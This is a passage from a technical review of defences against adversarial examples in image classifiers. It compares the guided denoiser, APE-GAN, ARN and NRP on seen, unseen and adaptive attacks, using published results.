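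The entry correctly labelled 691,044 of about 725,000 attacked pictures, which gave it the winning score of 95.3%. It took a median of 51 seconds for a batch of 100 pictures, compared with 126 seconds for the runner-up.

This score is much higher than the 69% to 75% in the ImageNet experiments, partly because the pictures were easier. The organisers labelled them with a trained classifier and then checked the labels by hand, which favours pictures that classifiers can recognise. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) report that their own classifier scored 97.9% on the clean pictures from the first development round.

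That classifier also shows how much secrecy could affect a defence's score. It won the first development round with 95.3%, almost exactly the score that later won the final. Tramèr and colleagues then published the model, so competitors could aim attacks directly at it. In the final it scored 77.3% and came 56th. Other improvements in the attacks may explain some of the fall, but competitors did not have the same opportunity to attack the guided denoisers.

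The team behind the denoisers also won both of the competition's attack tracks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes its method, which is iterative FGSM except that each step follows a running total of the gradients so far instead of the latest gradient alone. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the team built its untargeted attack on the same types of classifier it used for the denoisers' corpus. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* lists one of the eight as a ResNet-152 instead of a ResNet-101. Either way, the denoisers had trained on attacks closely related to the highest-scoring one in the competition. This may have helped them, although the corpus contained no attacks with momentum.

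### How much work the denoiser saved

Liao and colleagues presented the amount of training data their denoiser needs as an advantage over ensemble adversarial training. By their figures, the denoiser needed at most 6.3 million image presentations, counting repeats, and ensemble adversarial training needed about 240 million, or 38 times as many. The ratio should be higher, because the 240 million figure is based on 200 passes through the 1.2 million ImageNet images, while Tramèr and colleagues report 280 passes for the Inception v3 models, which makes about 336 million presentations.

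However, the larger totals include learning to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, which the denoiser's ready-trained classifier could already do. Tramèr and colleagues' figures for Inception ResNet v2 help to separate this work from learning to resist attacks. The network needed 175 passes with ensemble adversarial training and a baseline version needed about 160, so only about 15 passes, or 18 million presentations, were extra. That is about three times the denoiser's total, rather than 38 or 53 times.

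The presentations also differ in how much computation they take. In ensemble adversarial training, each picture goes forward and backward through the classifier once, and half of the pictures need an additional gradient evaluation for the attack. Over 175 passes, the attacks alone would take about 105 million evaluations, compared with 1.44 million for the denoiser's corpus. Tramèr and colleagues note that they could have computed some of these gradients in advance. In denoiser training, each presentation sends two pictures forward through the classifier, sends one gradient back, and also trains the denoiser, which is itself a sizeable network. The finished system must also run the denoiser on every picture it classifies, while an adversarially trained classifier takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

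The method therefore did save computation for anyone who already had a good classifier, but the number of passes doesn't measure that saving well. A fair comparison would count the arithmetic operations in each run, including those used to generate the attacks.

The need for attacked pictures seems more of a disadvantage when compared with defences that don't use them. Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers on Gaussian noise, which a computer can add to a picture without running a classifier. Some later purifiers learn from clean pictures alone. Adversarial training also needs attacked pictures, and its data needs may be even greater than the guided denoiser's. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) describes it as needing ever larger and better artificial datasets to stay effective.

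### When the corpus has to be made again

A training set built from attacks on one classifier may not suit another. When Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser for the adversarially trained Inception v3, they made a new dataset, replacing the attacks on the ordinary Inception v3 with attacks on the adversarially trained version.

In a separate experiment they trained a denoiser for the same classifier on the original corpus. Against attacks built on Inception v4, the denoiser trained on the new corpus scored 74.7% at ε = 4 and 72.1% at ε = 16, compared with 75.2% and 73.8% for the one trained on the original corpus. Remaking the pictures therefore brought no benefit against these attacks. The two experiments used different attacks in their other tests, so we can't tell from those results whether the new corpus helped elsewhere.

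Liao and colleagues also tested whether a denoiser could protect a classifier that had not guided its training. They placed the denoiser guided by Inception v3 in front of a ResNet and compared it with one guided by the ResNet itself.

| In front of the ResNet | Clean | Attacks built on Inception v3, ε = 4 | Attacks built on Inception v3, ε = 16 | Attacks built on Inception v4, ε = 4 | Attacks built on Inception v4, ε = 16 |
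|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.5% | 63.3% | 38.4% | 67.8% | 48.6% |
| Denoiser guided by Inception v3 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 71.7% | 76.1% | 72.7% |
| Denoiser guided by the ResNet | 78.4% | 76.1% | 72.9% | 76.5% | 74.6% |

A denoiser trained for a different classifier was never more than two points worse. Someone with several classifiers could therefore train one denoiser for all of them and accept slightly worse results.

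The result is weaker evidence about classifiers of an unfamiliar type. Five of the seven attack settings in the training corpus targeted a ResNet, alone or with the other two classifiers, so the denoiser had already trained on perturbations designed to fool such networks. The test attacks were also less effective against the ResNet than against Inception v3. Without a defence, the strongest attack reduced accuracy to 25.3% on the ResNet and 4.8% on Inception v3.

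To test whether the corpus must include every class of object, the team rebuilt it from 750 classes, with 40 pictures each to keep the total at 30,000, and tested the denoiser on the remaining 250 classes. Against attacks built on Inception v3, it scored 73.9% at ε = 4 and 65.7% at ε = 16. The denoiser trained on all the classes had scored 75.2% and 69.2% on its own test pictures. Against attacks built on Inception v4 at ε = 16, both denoisers scored 72.2%.

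So the denoiser mostly learned something about perturbations that does not depend on the object in the picture. It had some help with the missing classes, because the Inception v3 that guided it had learned all 1,000. The experiment suggests that a few tens of thousands of original images are enough for a training set, and that they need not cover every class the classifier can recognise.

### What the tests left out

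The test pictures came from ImageNet's validation set, so the denoiser had not trained on any of the originals. The attacks used on them were much closer to those in the training set.

Liao and colleagues used FGSM and four-step iterative FGSM at ε = 4 and ε = 16 for their "white-box" set. The main text describes both as attacks on Inception v3, but the paper's list of attacks and its supplement specify that the iterative attack used Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 and the ResNet together. That attack still fits the paper's definition of "white-box", which only requires the target model to be among the classifiers attacked. Both methods had also supplied training pictures, with the same classifiers and within the same range of ε.

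The "black-box" set used the same two methods on Inception v4. Only the classifier that supplied the gradients was new to the denoiser, and it belongs to the same family as Inception v3. A high score on this set is evidence that the denoiser can handle FGSM from another classifier, but not evidence about attacks that compute their perturbations in some other way. Other researchers later tested this more directly by leaving whole attack methods out of the training set.

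The denoiser's advantage over adversarial training also depended on the number of steps in the attack. In the test with attacks built on five classifiers, the denoiser was clearly ahead against single-step FGSM. Against the eight-step version, it scored 69.2% to the adversarially trained network's 67.6% at ε = 4, but at ε = 16 the two defences scored 59.4% and 59.3%. The denoiser had trained on eight-step attacks against three classifiers, while Tramèr and colleagues had trained their network only on a single-step attack. Their network therefore did about as well at ε = 16 with less relevant training data.

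Liao and colleagues acknowledged that the denoiser's ability "depends on the representability of the training set". They hoped to find a better set of training attacks and proposed adding ones from adversarial transformation networks, which are trained to produce perturbations directly.

Recent tests suggest that attacks of this general type were a serious gap. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compares many transferred attacks on the same set of defences, including the guided denoiser. A basic attack built on four classifiers fooled the denoiser 63.0% of the time. LTP, an attack that trains a network to generate perturbations that disrupt a classifier's internal features, fooled it 97.3% of the time. An adversarially trained classifier did better against both attacks, which fooled it 43.4% and 41.1% of the time. Some other attacks gave the opposite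 result. SGM, built on a single ResNet, fooled the denoiser 25.3% of the time and the adversarially trained classifier 41.3%.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) also reports transferred attacks that rarely fooled the guided denoiser. Two older methods, DIM and TIM, succeeded only 6.9% and 16.9% of the time when they built their attacks using only Inception v3. A designer who tested only against DIM would have thought the denoiser almost secure. The two papers used different source classifiers, so their figures are not directly comparable.

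Narrow test sets remain common. *Trans-defense* (2025) evaluates a newer denoiser on 32-by-32-pixel images against FGSM, PGD, iterative FGSM and momentum iterative FGSM, which all follow the sign of the classifier's gradient. The perturbations are also smaller in testing than in training. On CIFAR-10, for example, they are 0.05 in testing and 0.15 in training, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

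## A test with attacks left out of the training set

In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021), Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained several denoisers on two attacks and tested them on other attacks. The denoisers included the guided denoiser and a new one that the team designed for unseen attacks. APE-GAN, an older denoiser in their comparison, had already been tested in this way on a smaller scale.

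### APE-GAN and its single training attack

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, trained two networks against each other. The generator takes in an attacked picture and outputs a cleaned one, and the discriminator learns to tell cleaned pictures from clean originals. The generator's loss has two parts:

L = 0.7 · L_mse + 0.3 · L_adv

L_mse is the mean squared pixel difference between the cleaned picture and the original. L_adv falls as the discriminator assigns a higher probability to the cleaned picture being an original. The discriminator tended to learn faster than the generator, so Shen and colleagues updated the generator twice at each step.

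All the training attacks used FGSM, with one budget for each dataset. The MNIST budget was 0.3, for pixel values between 0 and 1. MNIST budgets are usually this large because the digits are almost pure black and white and stay readable.

APE-GAN reduced the MNIST error on FGSM examples from 96.3% to 2.8%. The errors were lower, between 1.2% and 2.2%, on four unseen attacks that search for a very small change that still fools the classifier. On two other unseen attacks, which change only a few pixels, the errors were 27.0% and 38.6%. Even with FGSM, the attack used in training, raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the error from 2.8% to 21.0%.

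The ImageNet results did not follow this pattern. The error was 40.1% on FGSM, the attack seen in training, and between 26.1% and 45.9% on the unseen attacks, several of which caused fewer errors than FGSM. Shen and colleagues used more than one classifier for each dataset, which makes some of these comparisons less clear, but the MNIST errors of 2.8% and 38.6% come from the same classifier.

### Two attacks for training and the rest for testing

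Zhou and colleagues ran a larger test, protecting a small convolutional classifier on MNIST and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They trained each denoiser on clean images and examples from two attacks. In the main version, both attacks were PGD. One was untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success, and the other aimed for a particular wrong label.

The test added six methods:

- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier.
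- DDN ("decoupling direction and norm") has the same aim but adjusts the direction and the size of the change separately, which makes it faster.
- AutoAttack's four parts, as listed in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), are two automatic versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and one that uses only the classifier's output scores.
- JSMA calculates how strongly each pixel affects the label and changes the most influential ones first, so it changes few pixels but may change them a lot.
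- The spatial transformation attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values.
- The Wasserstein attack shifts brightness between pixels, and its budget limits how much brightness moves and how far.

They also repeated PGD and AutoAttack with larger budgets: 0.4 instead of 0.3 on MNIST, and 0.05 instead of 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, every attack in the test caused an error rate of at least 98%. The guided denoiser's error rates were as follows.

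| Attack | Used in training? | Error on MNIST | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | Yes | 1.36% | 10.41% |
| PGD, untargeted | Yes | 1.89% | 39.44% |
| PGD, targeted | Yes | 1.30% | 23.03% |
| Carlini-Wagner | No | 1.67% | 13.26% |
| DDN | No | 1.54% | 16.02% |
| AutoAttack | No | 2.43% | 42.34% |
| JSMA | No | 50.62% | 38.65% |
| Spatial, untargeted | No | 21.32% | 42.89% |
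| Spatial, targeted | No | 36.41% | 31.97% |
| Wasserstein | No | 50.43% | 37.67% |
| PGD, larger budget | Method only | 75.79% | 57.97% |
| AutoAttack, larger budget | No | 90.34% | 58.41% |

On MNIST, the denoiser's error depended more on whether an attack resembled PGD than on whether it was in the training set. The error on AutoAttack was only 2.43%, although the denoiser wasn't trained on it. Two of AutoAttack's four parts are versions of PGD. Carlini-Wagner and DDN also follow the classifier's gradient and spread their changes over many pixels. They usually stop once they have fooled the classifier, so even an imperfect correction can restore the right label. JSMA, the spatial attack and the Wasserstein attack change the picture in other ways, and the denoiser failed on between a fifth and a half of their examples.

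The larger budget did even more damage, although it let PGD change each pixel by only a third more. Zhou and colleagues appear to have made all their PGD training examples with the default budget, so the denoiser may have learned to subtract a perturbation of one particular size. Liao and colleagues used a mix of budgets in their ImageNet dataset, but neither team tested whether mixing budgets helps against budgets larger than any used in training.

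In the same comparison, a classifier trained with DOA showed the opposite pattern to the guided denoiser. DOA is a form of adversarial training that places small square stickers on the picture, so, like JSMA, it changes only a few pixels. On MNIST, the DOA classifier had an error of 19.81% on JSMA, where the denoiser had 50.62%, but 65.23% on untargeted PGD, where the denoiser had 1.89%. Each defence did well on attacks that resembled its training examples.

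These results also make some recent scores less impressive. *Trans-defense* reports accuracies between 98.4% and 98.8% on MNIST for its denoiser and retrained classifier, all against attacks from the FGSM and PGD family. The guided denoiser did about as well on PGD in the 2021 test but still misclassified half of the JSMA examples.

### A weaker contrast on CIFAR-10

On MNIST, the guided denoiser's error was about 27 times as high on JSMA as on untargeted PGD, but on CIFAR-10 it was slightly lower on JSMA than on PGD. The denoiser did only 3.5 points worse on the untargeted spatial attack than on untargeted PGD, and slightly better on the Wasserstein attack.

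This is mainly because the denoiser already struggled with the attacks it had trained on. An error of 39.44% on a seen attack leaves less room for the error to rise on an unseen one. The pictures are also harder to restore, because a denoiser for small colour photographs has to recover intermediate shades and textures, while one for MNIST can push nearly every pixel towards black or white. The larger budget still raised the error on untargeted PGD by 18.5 points.

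The CIFAR-10 results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the MNIST results. Carlini-Wagner and DDN, both left out of training, caused fewer errors than either attack used in training, so leaving an attack out does not by itself make it harder to remove. An attack's strength matters as well as its novelty, but the test cannot fully separate the two because the budgets of such different attacks have no common scale.

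### Removing the traces of the attack method

Zhou and colleagues proposed a denoiser meant to depend less on which attacks are used to train it. They reasoned that every attack has to leave the picture recognisable to people, so pictures attacked in different ways must share the features that identify the object. They called these attack-invariant features and named the denoiser the adversarial noise removing network (ARN).

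ARN has an encoder E, which turns an attacked picture x̃ into a list of features, and a decoder G, which rebuilds a clean picture from them. Another network, the attack discriminator D_A, takes in the features and predicts which of the K training attacks made the picture. Its loss is the usual one for classification:

L_DA = −average over attacks k of [ log p_k(E(x̃_k)) ]

Here x̃_k is a picture made with attack k, and p_k is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct attack. The encoder trains towards features that leave the discriminator equally unsure about every attack:

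L_att = −average over attacks k of [ (1/K) · Σ_j log p_j(E(x̃_k)) ]

With two attacks, this loss is lowest when the discriminator gives each a probability of one half. The two losses are not exact opposites, although *Divide and Conquer* (2025) describes the arrangement as a zero-sum game. An encoder trained only to make the discriminator wrong could cause it to swap the two attacks' labels, and the features would still reveal which attack was used. Training the encoder towards equal probabilities avoids this.

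Features that look the same for two kinds of PGD could still look different for a spatial attack. To reduce this risk, a second term pulls the features of every attack towards the same bell-shaped distribution:

L_nor = average over attacks k of [ KL(P_k ‖ N(0, I)) ]

P_k is the distribution of the features for attack k, and N(0, I) is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. The hope is that an unfamiliar attack will also produce features in the region where the decoder has learned to work.

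The decoder has a pixel loss, L_mse, and a loss L_adv from an image discriminator like the one in APE-GAN, which discourages blurry pictures. The complete losses are:

L_E = L_mse + λ₁·L_att + λ₂·L_nor

L_G = L_mse + θ·L_adv

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and θ balance the loss terms. All three were 1,000 times larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so a new dataset would probably need new settings. Unlike the guided denoiser's loss, none of these losses passes through the target classifier, although the training images still come from attacks on it.

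### How much ARN helped

The table compares three denoisers trained on the same two kinds of PGD.

| Attack | APE-GAN, MNIST | Guided denoiser, MNIST | ARN, MNIST | Guided denoiser, CIFAR-10 | ARN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, untargeted (seen) | 8.76% | 1.89% | 1.85% | 39.44% | 38.66% |
| AutoAttack | 12.40% | 2.43% | 2.38% | 42.34% | 38.94% |
| JSMA | 36.49% | 50.62% | 16.75% | 38.65% | 35.49% |
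| Spatial, targeted | 21.40% | 36.41% | 13.73% | 31.97% | 23.62% |
| Wasserstein | 33.95% | 50.43% | 25.79% | 37.67% | 24.17% |
| PGD, larger budget | 34.86% | 75.79% | 15.27% | 57.97% | 49.45% |

ARN hardly improved on the guided denoiser for attacks similar to PGD, but on MNIST it cut the error on JSMA by two thirds and the error on larger-budget PGD from 75.79% to 15.27%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, between 3 and 14 points for the last four attacks in the table. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with stickers had a lower error on JSMA (23.26%) than ARN.

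In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues used photographs of traffic signs with adversarial patches, which are printed patterns on part of the sign that cause a wrong label. They trained denoisers on two patches and tested them on those and two others. APE-GAN's error was 8.33% and 5.43% on the seen patches, and 21.56% and 24.71% on the unseen ones. ARN's error was 5.46% and 3.74% on the seen patches, and only 6.90% and 6.03% on the unseen ones.

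ARN also worked with other classifiers. The version trained on attacks against the ResNet was tested on untargeted PGD with two other types of network. Its error rates were 33.38% and 36.15%, compared with 38.66% for the ResNet itself.

To see which losses mattered, Zhou and colleagues retrained ARN on CIFAR-10 with one removed at a time. Without L_att, it did poorly on AutoAttack, larger-budget PGD and the untargeted spatial attack, none of which were in the training set. Removing L_nor substantially reduced accuracy on the spatial attack, as they had expected. Removing L_adv made little difference.

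The ablation supports the idea that hiding the attack method helps, but some of ARN's advantage on MNIST may come from its architecture. APE-GAN does not hide the attack method, yet its error on MNIST under larger-budget PGD was less than half the guided denoiser's. Both APE-GAN and ARN pass the image through an encoder and rebuild it, whereas the guided denoiser's lateral connections preserve fine detail, including parts of an unfamiliar perturbation. This explanation fails on CIFAR-10, where APE-GAN was worse than the guided denoiser on nearly every attack.

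If ARN learns by discarding whatever distinguishes its training attacks, two very different attacks should teach it more than two versions of PGD. The other difficulty is that this did not happen when Zhou and colleagues trained it on untargeted PGD and DDN, which differ more. Its errors on JSMA, the spatial attacks and the Wasserstein attack were all slightly higher than with the two versions of PGD, on both datasets. This is not decisive, because DDN's perturbations are smaller, which may have made them less useful for training.

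The comparison with adversarial training is harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifier had an error of 51.02% on untargeted PGD, compared with 38.66% for ARN. The 51.02% figure is close to the error of Mądry and colleagues' network under direct attack, so it probably comes from a direct attack too, whereas the denoisers' figures come from attacks that were designed without taking the denoiser into account.

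### Results when the attacker knows about the denoiser

Zhou and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. They joined each denoiser to the MNIST classifier and ran 40 steps of targeted PGD on the combination, with a budget of 0.3. ARN's error was 58.52%, up from 1.29% under the oblivious version of this attack. The guided denoiser's error was 62.50% and APE-GAN's was 99.84%. With a budget of 0.5, ARN's error was 99.95%.

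According to the paper, ARN reduced the error under this attack by 24% on average. That figure is the mean of a 41% reduction relative to APE-GAN and a 6% reduction relative to the guided denoiser. ARN's large advantage over the guided denoiser on unseen attacks had almost disappeared.

Another test used BPDA, a technique for attacking through a preprocessing step whose gradient is unavailable. The attacker runs the picture through the denoiser, computes the classifier's gradient at the denoised picture, and applies that gradient to the original picture, ignoring the denoiser's own gradient. With untargeted PGD, ARN's error was 24.65% on MNIST and 60.47% on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.01% and 89.06% for APE-GAN. But the attacker does not need this approximation, because ARN consists of ordinary networks whose gradients can be computed exactly. The direct attack on MNIST caused more than twice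 as much error, even though it had to produce a chosen label, which is harder.

ARN looked much stronger when the attacker used a different denoiser as a substitute. Attacks built on the guided denoiser and the classifier together gave ARN an error of 2.56%, and attacks built on APE-GAN gave 1.49%. These conditions favour ARN. Carlini and Wagner had recommended in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) that anyone claiming security against such an attacker should build the attack on a copy of the same defence. An attacker who knew ARN's design could train another ARN, and the 2021 results include no error rate for this case.

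In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner had already defeated APE-GAN. They attacked the generator and classifier together and found an adversarial example for every test picture they tried. On MNIST the average distortion was 2.17, against 2.04 for the classifier alone. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.43 to 0.72, so APE-GAN made the attack somewhat harder there. They also found that the generator added distortion to the attacked pictures instead of removing it, increasing their average distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8.

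Zhou and colleagues obtained similar results when they attacked APE-GAN with Carlini-Wagner and the guided denoiser with DDN, with error rates between 98% and 100%. Neither attack has a fixed distortion budget, so such high success rates are expected, and the size of the distortion would be more informative. They tested ARN only on the examples built for the other two denoisers, and its error rates on these were below 1.5%.

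### Changing the attacks in the training set

If a denoiser fails on a type of attack, the obvious remedy is to train it on that type. Zhou and colleagues tried this on MNIST by training ARN on untargeted PGD and untargeted spatial examples. The spatial examples replaced targeted PGD, so the training set still had only two attacks.

| Attack in the test | Trained on two kinds of PGD | Trained on PGD and DDN | Trained on PGD and spatial attacks |
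|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, untargeted | 1.85% | 1.91% | 3.66% |
| PGD, targeted | 1.29% | 1.80% | 2.51% |
| Spatial, untargeted | 9.08% | 10.14% | 6.52% |
| Spatial, targeted | 13.73% | 14.51% | 7.94% |
| Wasserstein | 25.79% | 28.50% | 16.32% |

The spatial examples reduced the error on all three attacks that rearrange the picture. The largest reduction was on the Wasserstein attack, which was still left out of the training set, so training on one attack of a new kind can help against similar attacks.

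However, both PGD error rates almost doubled, to 3.66% and 2.51%, although Zhou and colleagues write that they "remained" at those levels. Targeted PGD was no longer in the training set, which could explain why its error rose. Untargeted PGD was in all three training sets, but its error also rose, perhaps because PGD examples now made up a smaller share of the attacked pictures, or because one network had to learn two quite different corrections. In absolute terms the overall result was still good, since error rose by less than 2 points on PGD and fell by between 2.6 and 9.5 points on the other attacks.

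There was a similar trade-off when DDN replaced targeted PGD in the training set. On CIFAR-10, the guided denoiser's error on DDN fell from 16.02% to 10.04%, but its error on the untargeted spatial attack rose from 42.89% to 49.52%.

### Retraining as new attacks appear

Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing training attacks that roughly cover the ones a defender expects. If the expected attacks are all similar, one strong attack such as PGD may be enough. If they vary more, the training set should include more types, and the defender should add new attacks as they appear and retrain.

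This is sensible advice, but it protects only against attacks that the defender knows about. Until someone notices a new attack, makes examples with it and retrains the denoiser, the system has only whatever protection the old training set gives. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* makes the same criticism of adversarial training, and adds that training on one kind of perturbation sometimes makes a network more vulnerable to others.

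Recent experiments outside ordinary image denoising also find gaps between seen and unseen attacks. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) concerns classifiers that identify how a radio signal carries its information. An adversarially trained classifier's accuracy fell to 32.12% under the stronger setting of an unseen attack, while a denoiser that makes no assumption about the type of attack did better. The paper claims that its method removes the effects of any perturbation, but a handful of test attacks cannot establish that. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested detectors on images with patches that were not in the training data. A detector trained with a standard method of varying the pictures scored 86% on unseen patches and 78% when the pictures also contained noise.

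In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of repeatedly updating a classifier. They first trained it on CIFAR-10 against PGD with a limit on the total size of the change. It then classified 69.7% of pictures correctly under that attack, but only 2.08% under an unseen spatial attack. After further training on spatial examples alone, accuracy rose to 54.5% on the spatial attack and fell to 45.45% on the original one. After they trained it next against PGD with the usual limit on each pixel, accuracy on the spatial attack dropped to 11.17%.

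A defender can avoid some of this forgetting by keeping the old attacks in training. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions training on examples from every attack or only on the worst one for each picture. Both methods require running every attack on every picture. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, training a classifier from scratch against four attacks took 52 hours using every attack and 61 hours using the worst one. Picking one attack at random for each batch took 13 hours. The resulting classifier classified 30.8% of pictures correctly under all four attacks, compared with 30.4% for training on every attack and 37.4% for training on the worst one.

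They also looked for a way to make the original training carry over better to new attacks. They proved that, for a classifier h, the difference between its average losses under two attacks satisfies

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average of [ d₁(x) + d₂(x) ] + D

where d₁(x) and d₂(x) are the largest distances by which the two attacks can move the logits of picture x, M limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and D shrinks as the number of pictures grows. They therefore added a penalty on how far the training attack can move the logits. With this penalty, accuracy on the unseen spatial attack rose from 2.08% to 48.23% before the classifier had trained on any spatial examples. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.17% to 89.43%, and the initial training took twice as long.

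The guided denoiser's loss also compares logits, but only for attacked pictures made in advance. To compute their penalty, Dai and colleagues search at every training step for a perturbation that moves the logits far from their clean values.

A denoiser would be easier to update in one respect. Its classifier does not change, so the stored pictures from old attacks remain valid, and the defender only has to run the new attack, once for each original. Training on the old and new pictures together should limit forgetting, though the higher PGD errors in ARN's results suggest that it would not remove the trade-off entirely.

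## Making training examples without the target model or labels

The adversarial training sets described so far all came from attacks on particular classifiers. To protect an object detector, a defender would have to attack the detector and build a new set. In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) tried to make one set of examples that would work for many models. Their denoiser, the neural representation purifier (NRP), trains on examples made without labels, predicted classes or access to the model it will protect.

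### Moving the features instead of the label

The middle layers of an image network turn a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, which respond to things like edges, textures and parts of objects. Naseer and colleagues argued that a perturbation aimed at a classifier's final scores is tied to that classifier's task, whereas one that disrupts the features should also harm other models. They therefore look for the attacked picture x* that solves

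maximise Δ(x, x*) = d(F(x), F(x*)), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

Here F(x) is the list of features that a fixed network computes from picture x at one chosen layer, and d is a distance between two such lists. They called the result a self-supervised perturbation because the clean picture serves as the reference, in place of a label.

1. Choose a trained network and a layer. Naseer and colleagues used VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and took the features from the third layer of its third block.
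2. Run the clean picture through the network and keep its features.
3. Add random noise to a copy of the picture. Without the noise, the two sets of features would be identical, and the gradient would give no direction in which to move.
4. Run the copy through the network, measure the distance between the two sets of features, and compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the pixels.
5. Move every pixel value a small step κ in the direction that increases the distance, then clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original.
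6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, and pair the final picture with its clean original.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to

x*ₙ₊₁ = clip(x*ₙ + κ · sign(∇Δ(x, x*ₙ)))

which is iterative FGSM with the feature distance Δ in place of the classification loss J. FGSM needs a label or a predicted class, and a street scene with cars, people and a dog has no single ImageNet class. The feature distance needs neither, so it works for any picture, and the perturbation cannot carry traces of a label.

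These perturbations are also strong attacks. With ε = 16, they reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 from 95.3% to 5.3%, although Naseer and colleagues had built them using only VGG-16. DIM, a transferred attack that randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient, reduced accuracy to 14.7% when it used VGG-16 as its source, and FGSM reduced it to 32.6%. DIM was stronger against an Inception ResNet v2 from ensemble adversarial training, which kept 53.7% accuracy under DIM and 58.0% under the new attack. The perturbations also worked on other tasks. They reduced the pixel accuracy of SegNet, a network that assigns every pixel to a category such as road or building, from 79.7% to 32.6%.

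Naseer and colleagues compared VGG, AlexNet and SqueezeNet at several layers and found that perturbations from the middle of VGG fooled other networks most often. They suggest that earlier layers respond only to simple patterns and that later ones are too closely tied to the classes. They measured how often each version fooled a classifier, so they used a classifier to design the attack, though not to generate the examples.

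### Purifier, critic and feature extractor

Training involves three networks. The purifier P takes in the attacked picture and outputs a cleaned one. The critic C learns to distinguish cleaned pictures from clean originals, like the discriminator in APE-GAN. The feature extractor F is the fixed VGG network, which both creates the perturbations and measures how well the purifier has removed them. The purifier's loss is

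L = 0.005 · L_adv + 0.01 · L_img + L_feat

with three terms:

- L_feat is the mean absolute difference between the features of the clean picture, F(x), and those of the cleaned one, F(P(x*)). It works like the guided denoiser's loss, except that the features come from VGG instead of the target model.
- L_img is the distance ‖P(x*) − x‖₂ between the pixels of the two pictures, which encourages smooth output.
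- L_adv = −log σ(C(P(x*)) − C(x)) falls as the critic scores the cleaned picture higher relative to the original. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. This term helps to restore fine texture.

When Naseer and colleagues removed the feature loss, training did not converge to a useful purifier. Removing the pixel loss made the defence only slightly worse. Unlike the guided denoiser, their purifier has no direct connection from its input to its output, because such a connection could carry the perturbation through.

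The paper describes the method as adversarial training, with one step that maximises the feature distance and another that minimises it. The method only partly resembles the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, because the attack is computed against VGG, which never changes, and doesn't take the purifier into account. The purifier is therefore never trained on perturbations designed to get past it.

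The training pictures were 25,000 photographs chosen at random from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and used without their labels. Liao and colleagues had used 30,000 originals, so the new method did not greatly reduce the number of pictures.

### Transferred attacks on ImageNet classifiers

For the main test, Naseer and colleagues put the purifier in front of an Inception ResNet v2 trained with ensemble adversarial training. The table shows the success rates of attacks built on an ensemble of four other classifiers, with ε up to 16. The translation-invariant versions of these attacks smooth the gradient so that the perturbation still works if the picture shifts slightly.

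| Attack | Guided denoiser | APE-GAN | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.9% | 32.0% | 3.7% |
| FGSM, translation-invariant | 29.9% | 42.1% | 7.9% |
| Momentum iterative FGSM | 38.6% | 44.6% | 10.1% |
| Momentum iterative FGSM, translation-invariant | 73.3% | 69.3% | 27.8% |
| DIM | 57.7% | 59.6% | 11.4% |
| DIM, translation-invariant | 82.6% | 74.5% | 31.9% |

NRP did far better on everything except plain FGSM, which the guided denoiser already handled well. On FGSM attacks built on Inception v3 alone, the guided denoiser was slightly ahead, at 2.1% against NRP's 3.2%. The paper's abstract highlights the fall from 82.6% to 31.9% as an improvement on the previous state of the art, but APE-GAN had already reached 74.5% on that attack.

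These defences differ in their networks, losses and training pictures, so the table cannot show how much the label-free examples contributed. A smaller experiment by Naseer and colleagues isolates that contribution better. They trained separate versions of their purifier on Gaussian noise, FGSM examples and self-supervised perturbations, and tested each against a translation-invariant attack built on several classifiers. The noise version was ineffective, the FGSM version was somewhat better, and the self-supervised version was the best.

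All the attacks in the table limit the change to each pixel, as the training attack does. The paper has no results for JSMA or for the spatial and Wasserstein attacks, against which the guided denoiser performed poorly on MNIST in 2021. The claim that NRP generalises to unseen attacks is therefore well supported only for attacks with a per-pixel limit.

### One purifier for three tasks

Naseer and colleagues then used the same purifier, without retraining it, to protect Mask R-CNN, a network that finds the objects in a picture and outlines each one. The attack was CDA, a method from their earlier work that trains a network to generate perturbations. In the results below, classification scores are accuracies, and detection and segmentation scores are mean average precision, which rises as the network finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

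| Task | Clean, no purifier | Clean, with NRP | Attacked at ε = 16, no purifier | Attacked at ε = 16, with NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 97.8 | 95.6 | 30.9 | 96.0 |
| Object detection | 59.9 | 54.4 | 8.1 | 50.3 |
| Segmentation | 56.8 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 47.3 |

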